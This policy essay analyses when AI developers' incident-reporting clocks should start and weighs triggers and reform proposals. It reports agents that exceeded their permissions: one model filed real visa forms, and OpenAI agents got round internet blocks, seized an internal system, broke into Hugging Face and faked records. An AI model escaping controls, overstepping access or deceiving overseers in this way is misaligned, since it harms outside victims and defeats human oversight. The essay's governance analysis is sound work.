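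False reassurance does more harm than a false alarm. When the government's cybersecurity agency contacted Australian Clinical Labs in March 2022, the company's early reply was wrong and gave the agency less reason to press further. The company had found no sign of theft, but it had only an hour of firewall logs and was unlikely to find one. A first report should state what the firm has checked and what it couldn't check, so that an official can tell whether a firm that found nothing was able to look.

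## Which trigger suits which AI incident

A first report can contain only what the firm knows when the deadline arrives, so the best trigger depends on which facts about an incident come out early. AI incidents differ a good deal in this respect:

- *Plain acts.* An agent enters an outsider's computer system. What it did is clear within days, but what that signifies isn't.
- *Disputed harms.* Someone self-harms after long conversations with a chatbot. The injury is certain, but the chatbot's part in it is not.
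- *Ambiguous behaviour.* A model appears to deceive its developer. No harm has followed, and the same record supports an innocent explanation.
- *Aggregate harms.* A screening system rejects too many applicants from one group. Each rejection looks ordinary, and only the pattern reveals the problem.

The table compares the triggers on speed, false alarms, resistance to delay and the usefulness of the report.

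| Trigger | Plain act | Disputed harm | Ambiguous behaviour | Aggregate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Fast, accurate and hard to delay, but the deadline may pass before the firm knows | Workable only if it runs from a complaint | Workable only if the list names visible acts, such as deleting a log | No event to count from |
| Suspicion | Fast, with little gain over discovery because the act is easy to confirm | Fast and hard to delay; many coincidences, so reports are useful mainly in bulk | Fast, but false alarms could swamp the office | Early, but based on anecdotes |
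| Discovery | Fast and useful, though the firm may dispute the date | Good if it means learning of the injury, poor if it means learning the cause | The firm can say it discovered odd behaviour, not deception | Starts only when someone tests for a pattern |
| Reasonable belief | Slightly slower than discovery, with fewer false alarms | Slow, because belief about the cause is open to argument | Good for visible acts, slow for motives | Accurate after a test, but the firm can avoid testing |
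| Determination | Slow if the firm must first judge the significance | May never come | Slowest, and easiest to delay | Slow, though the report may be thorough |

### Acts that are plain from the start

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a minor example. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

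An official could understand that account in a minute. Judging whether the behaviour points to a larger danger is much harder, and requiring Anthropic to do that first would delay the report without making the account more accurate.

An occurrence trigger works well here if the clock starts when the firm receives notice of the act, as it does for car crashes. Discovery and reasonable belief triggers are nearly as good, because logs or the victim's records usually confirm the act quickly. A determination trigger might filter out trivial events like the visa forms, but so could a rule under which firms report break-ins within days and harmless mistakes in a monthly batch.

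Notice from a victim helps only if the victim knows whose agent was involved, and Hugging Face didn't. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. These would let a victim start the reporting clock by emailing the developer.

### Harms with a disputed cause

When a family tells a developer that a relative died after confiding in its chatbot, the date of the death is certain, but whether the chatbot caused it may stay in dispute for years. Under a determination trigger, the developer can justify never reporting the death, because it can sincerely believe that its product wasn't responsible. A reasonable-belief trigger isn't much better if the developer must reasonably believe that its product caused the death.

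The suspicion trigger used for medicines best suits complaints that link a chatbot to a death or serious injury. Such a complaint would start the clock if it identified the chatbot, the death or injury, a real person who was harmed and a real person making the complaint. The developer could dispute the link in its report.

A broad trigger could produce too many reports. If signs of suicidal intent in a conversation required a report, OpenAI alone would have to report more than a million users a week. A rule that covered every death among users would also include many deaths unrelated to the chatbot. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year whatever it wrote. The company would then have to report 10,000 deaths a year that the chatbot didn't cause. Requiring a complaint that links the death to the chatbot would exclude most of these,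 but it would also exclude deaths where the family never saw the conversations.

One such report is weak evidence of cause, but pooling many reports across developers could show that one chatbot attracts an unusually large share of complaints about self-harm. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that reports can't show the size of a risk without usage figures, which crash and drug reports also lack. A law could require developers to supply usage figures once a year.

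### Behaviour that needs interpreting

Apparent deception is the hardest case for every trigger, because the evidence usually sits in the developer's own logs and is open to interpretation.

The clock should start when the firm believes the system took a specific, checkable action, rather than when it settles on an interpretation of that action. An engineer can check in an afternoon whether "the model deleted three log entries it had no permission to delete", whereas "the model deceived us" is an interpretation. Sidhu and colleagues draw the same distinction in their proposed reporting form, where firms are asked to describe what the system did and to "avoid causal explanations" in that part of the form.

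Gomez and colleagues offer criteria for choosing which of these acts to list. They would escalate an event before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. They model this on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Theft of model weights fits the criteria well, because the thief can use the weights where the developer can't see. Deletion of a log entry in a closed test probably doesn't meet them, and would belong in a periodic summary unless it formed part of a pattern.

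### Harms that show only in the aggregate

Biased decisions have no natural starting date. Gomez and colleagues call such problems "standing conditions" and point out that a trigger based on whether harm is present would either stay on permanently or never go off. They propose monitoring the rate of harm and reporting when it moves outside a set tolerance, as payment firms do with fraud losses.

Suppose a law required the supplier of a screening system to compare two groups' pass rates every quarter, and to report if one group's rate was more than three percentage points below the other's. With 1,300 equally qualified applicants from each group per quarter and a pass rate of about 30%, a fair system would exceed that limit by chance in about one quarter in 20. A system with a true gap of three points would exceed it about half the time. Over a year, the rule would trigger at least one report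 for about 94% of systems with that gap and about 18% of fair ones.

Those error rates are tolerable if the first report leads only to a closer look. The fixed test date is the rule's main strength, because the supplier can't postpone the trigger by declining to investigate. But the rule works only for harms that someone can already measure. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on users' psychological risks, but in categories that don't match, so a regulator couldn't yet set one tolerance for both. Still, Anthropic's measure of conversations that might disempower users rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and a tolerance rule could detect that kind of change.

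Aggregate harm can also build up quickly. At the peak, users of the Grok image generator were producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents with the same root cause and judge their severity together, as the EU's financial rules already do. The reporting clock would then start when the incidents became serious as a group, which in Grok's case might have taken only hours.

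### The Hugging Face breach under four laws

If the Hugging Face breach had met every law's threshold, and New York's and Illinois's laws had already been in force, OpenAI's deadline would have depended on when it knew enough to start the reporting clock.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the early dates from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task found that it could write files to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Other agents started leaving one another notes there, and on 26 May agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 26 June they exploited a more serious flaw that let them run commands on it, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage.

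An internal OpenAI team saw some of the activity in May. The first row of the table assumes that the team knew of the internet access on the day it began. The EU column uses the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Date of knowledge | What OpenAI had learned | California, 15 days | New York and Illinois, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
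| 26 May | Agents were leaving notes and reaching the internet | 10 June | 29 May | 31 May |
| 27 June | An alert showed unusual activity, which staff traced to a test | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal system | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
| 20 July | Its models had probably broken into Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |
| 26 August | The outside review had found faked records | 10 September | 29 August | 31 August |

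Changing the date of knowledge from 26 May to 20 July delays every reporting deadline by 55 days, while using New York's reporting window instead of California's changes the deadline by only 12 days.

The break-in began on 11 July. If the clock had started in May, every law would have required a report at least a month before the break-in. If it had started on 20 July, none would have required one until a week after the break-in had ended. The length of the reporting window matters only for start dates in between. If the clock had started on 27 June, New York's deadline would have fallen 11 days before the break-in and California's a day after it began.

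On 21 July, OpenAI told the public about its models' role. If that had counted as a report, it would have met every deadline that ran from 20 July. If the deadlines had run from 26 May, it would have been 41 days late in California and 53 days late in New York and Illinois.

Nobody can discover in May a break-in that happens in July, so the May date can start the clock only if the agents' earlier behaviour was itself reportable, or if the law treats the whole episode as one incident. In the first note that Willison describes, an agent asked whether any other agent had a missing file, which is hardly deception. Getting round the block on internet access is closer to deception, but whether it qualifies is still a matter of interpretation.

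Under the laws as written, 5 July is the earliest date with a good argument for it, because OpenAI knew by then that agents had seized one of its own systems. OpenAI could argue for a date in August, because the strongest public evidence of deception came from the outside review. That argument is weaker in Illinois to the extent that OpenAI's staff had already read the transcripts, and stronger in New York if the later of the two dates applies there.

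A law that listed "an agent reaches the internet without permission" as a reportable event would have avoided most of this. The clock would have started when the team saw it happen, whatever the agents were trying to do. An official who read a report in June could have questioned OpenAI before it resumed the tests on 7 July, though the report might not have prevented the break-in.

### Where the reform proposals differ

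Most proposals for better reporting concern which events firms should report and how much they should say, and few deal with when the clock starts. Wei and Heim, for example, compare reporting systems on seven dimensions, none of which is the trigger. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and chose Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the process. "Immediately" sets a window but no trigger, so a firm still deciding whether it has an incident could claim to be on time.

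Arnold and Llerena want firms to report more events but give less detail about each at first, so that firms don't need to know beforehand what the reporting is meant to uncover. They would require firms to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if no one is injured, along with unexpected events that would change how officials see the risks. If a full report would get in the way of stopping an incident, the firm could send a simple notice and add the details later.

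They would also allow a relaxed deadline for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, and reserve urgent reports for the few that need a rapid response. This is less convincing, because OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed passwords belonging to several other outsiders, who needed to change them at once, even without knowing why the agents had wanted them.

GovAI's brief would extend reporting to near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and would require independent investigations of the most serious cases. It notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but that EU rules did not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

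The Frontier Model Forum wants precise definitions tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm, because too many reports can make the serious ones easy to miss. It would leave near misses and early warnings to voluntary sharing. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum describes the first year's results as promising.

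The events of 2026 count against relying on voluntary sharing alone. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, developers found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This suggests that voluntary sharing gave members too little reason to look for incidents. It doesn't prove that they held anything back, since a firm can't share an incident it hasn't found.

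California's officials also favour a narrow scope. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. It is sensible to exclude a criminal's break-in to a developer's payroll system, because an AI safety office would learn nothing from it. But in the Hugging Face incident, the developer's own models carried out the attack. A law could exclude attacks on AI companies and still cover those carried out by their models.

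Gailmard and colleagues appear to side with the narrow camp. They recommend first requiring reports of only a few severe kinds of event, taking voluntary reports of lesser ones, and widening the scope as the agency gains experience. But their examples of severe events include security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior", so the two camps are closer than they look. Even this narrow list could cover the Hugging Face breach, which California officials say their state's law did not cover.

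*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, treats the handling of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Its general approach is to let companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. Applied to reporting, this approach favours a trigger whose date an official can check. Officials can check the date of a determination only if the company must also record when it learned each important fact.

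The proposals come closest to agreeing on how much a first report should say about cause. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the European Commission's brief first report with the OECD's framework, under which firms are asked to classify causes in detail from the start. Their own form is closer to the Commission's. Firms list *suspected* contributing factors or tick "unknown", and can mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown.

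Such a form asks for about the right amount of information, because a company can complete it in a day without guessing and an official can see which answers are certain. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers, and a reluctant company could mark nearly everything as unknown. Asking what the company has checked so far would make it harder to avoid answering in this way.

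### Testing a candidate rule

The following rule combines parts of these proposals with time limits from other industries:

1. The law lists visible events, such as an agent entering an outsider's system without permission, a theft of model weights, or a model disabling or falsifying its monitoring.
2. A developer has 72 hours to send a short notice after learning facts that would justify a reasonable belief that a listed event has happened.
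3. If a member of staff has taken a warning seriously and the firm still can't tell after 10 working days whether a listed event happened, it must send a notice saying so.
4. A report on cause and significance is due within 60 days of the notice. If the firm hasn't finished, it reports what it has found and gives a completion date.

The rule assumes that a firm can establish what happened well before it knows why. The Hugging Face case supports this: OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on 20 July, while outsiders were still working out why the models did it in August. The assumption is weaker when several companies' software runs together, because a firm can't reasonably believe that "an agent disabled the monitoring" until it has worked out what disabled it. That is still much easier than establishing whether the agent meant to deceive anyone or could cause a catastrophe.

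It also assumes that a notice is useful even if it doesn't give a cause. That is clearly true for a break-in or a theft. A notice that a model altered its logs is less useful by itself, but an office that receives similar notices from three developers can compare them and see a pattern that no single developer could.

The third assumption is that reasonable belief leaves less room for delay than determination. In the invented case of the agent that switched off monitoring software, a firm that recovers the agent's commands on day 10 must send its notice by day 13. A firm that reads the alert on day 3 but does not follow up must send its notice by day 17, 10 working days after reading the alert. Under a determination trigger, the second firm could wait until day 43. The improvement depends on somebody taking the alert seriously, so a firm that never reads its alerts has no incentive to investigate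 and faces no penalty under this rule.

Finally, the rule assumes that 60 days is enough to learn something about the cause. If OpenAI had sent a notice on 23 July, its full report would have been due on 21 September, and both its own technical report and the outside review appeared in August. The organisers of METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents initially planned for it to last eight weeks, just under the limit. These are well-resourced investigations of unusually prominent incidents, so a smaller firm would probably need the extension more often. A firm could also ask for repeated extensions, so an office would have to be willing to refuse.

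The rule suits plain acts and the visible part of ambiguous behaviour. It does little for disputed harms or biased decisions, which need a complaint trigger and scheduled tests. Listing "the chatbot contributed to a death" would bring back the argument about causation that the list is meant to avoid.

### Objections to the rule

A small office could receive more notices than it can review. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, and that states usually have less money and expertise. Few firms train models large enough to fall under the state laws, but each could have many incidents to report. If one developer's agents take 10 million actions a day on outside websites and one in a million breaks a listed rule, the developer would file about 300 notices a month.

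This is a good reason to keep the list short and to accept monthly totals for minor events, which is close to Arnold and Llerena's suggestion of aggregated reports. It does little to justify starting the clock later, because the firm would still have to report the same 300 events unless it decided they weren't reportable.

Firms also fear that an early notice will become evidence in a lawsuit before they know whether they did anything wrong. A clause stating that a notice isn't an admission would help, as it does for medicines. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour, which would protect firms that report early and candidly from some penalties. Gailmard and colleagues would deny that protection for wilful negligence or misconduct. The protection should cover the act of reporting and not the incident, because otherwise a developer could escape liability for an injury by reporting it. Arnold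 and Llerena observe that under voluntary reporting, firms that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A mandatory rule would reduce that unfairness.

Any list will contain vague words. "Without permission" is clear when an agent exploits a security flaw, but less clear in the case of the State Department's visa form, which was open to anyone and which the model used without bypassing any security. Officials could publish worked examples and revise the list every year, if the legislature gives them the power to make rules. The Frontier Model Forum wants the firms that must report to help write the definitions. These firms know best which events their systems can detect, but they have an interest in a short list, so outside researchers should take part too.

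The most serious objection is that developers might monitor less, as they might under any early trigger. GovAI proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve. That would address missing logs, but developers could still leave logs unread, so a state office would also need to sample stored records periodically for anything the developer had overlooked. Few state offices could do that today without hiring outside experts.

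The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers will also share less with each other if what they say in a private forum can trigger a reporting duty. The law could provide that learning about another company's incident never starts a firm's own reporting clock. But if a competitor's warning leads a developer to find the same problem in its own model, the developer should have to report it like any other.

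A reporting duty on large developers can't cover every incident. Matias and Zhang describe an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Developers don't monitor those copies, so they wouldn't learn the facts that start a deadline. The first person able to report such an attack will often be a victim. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows but doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to review reports from the public.
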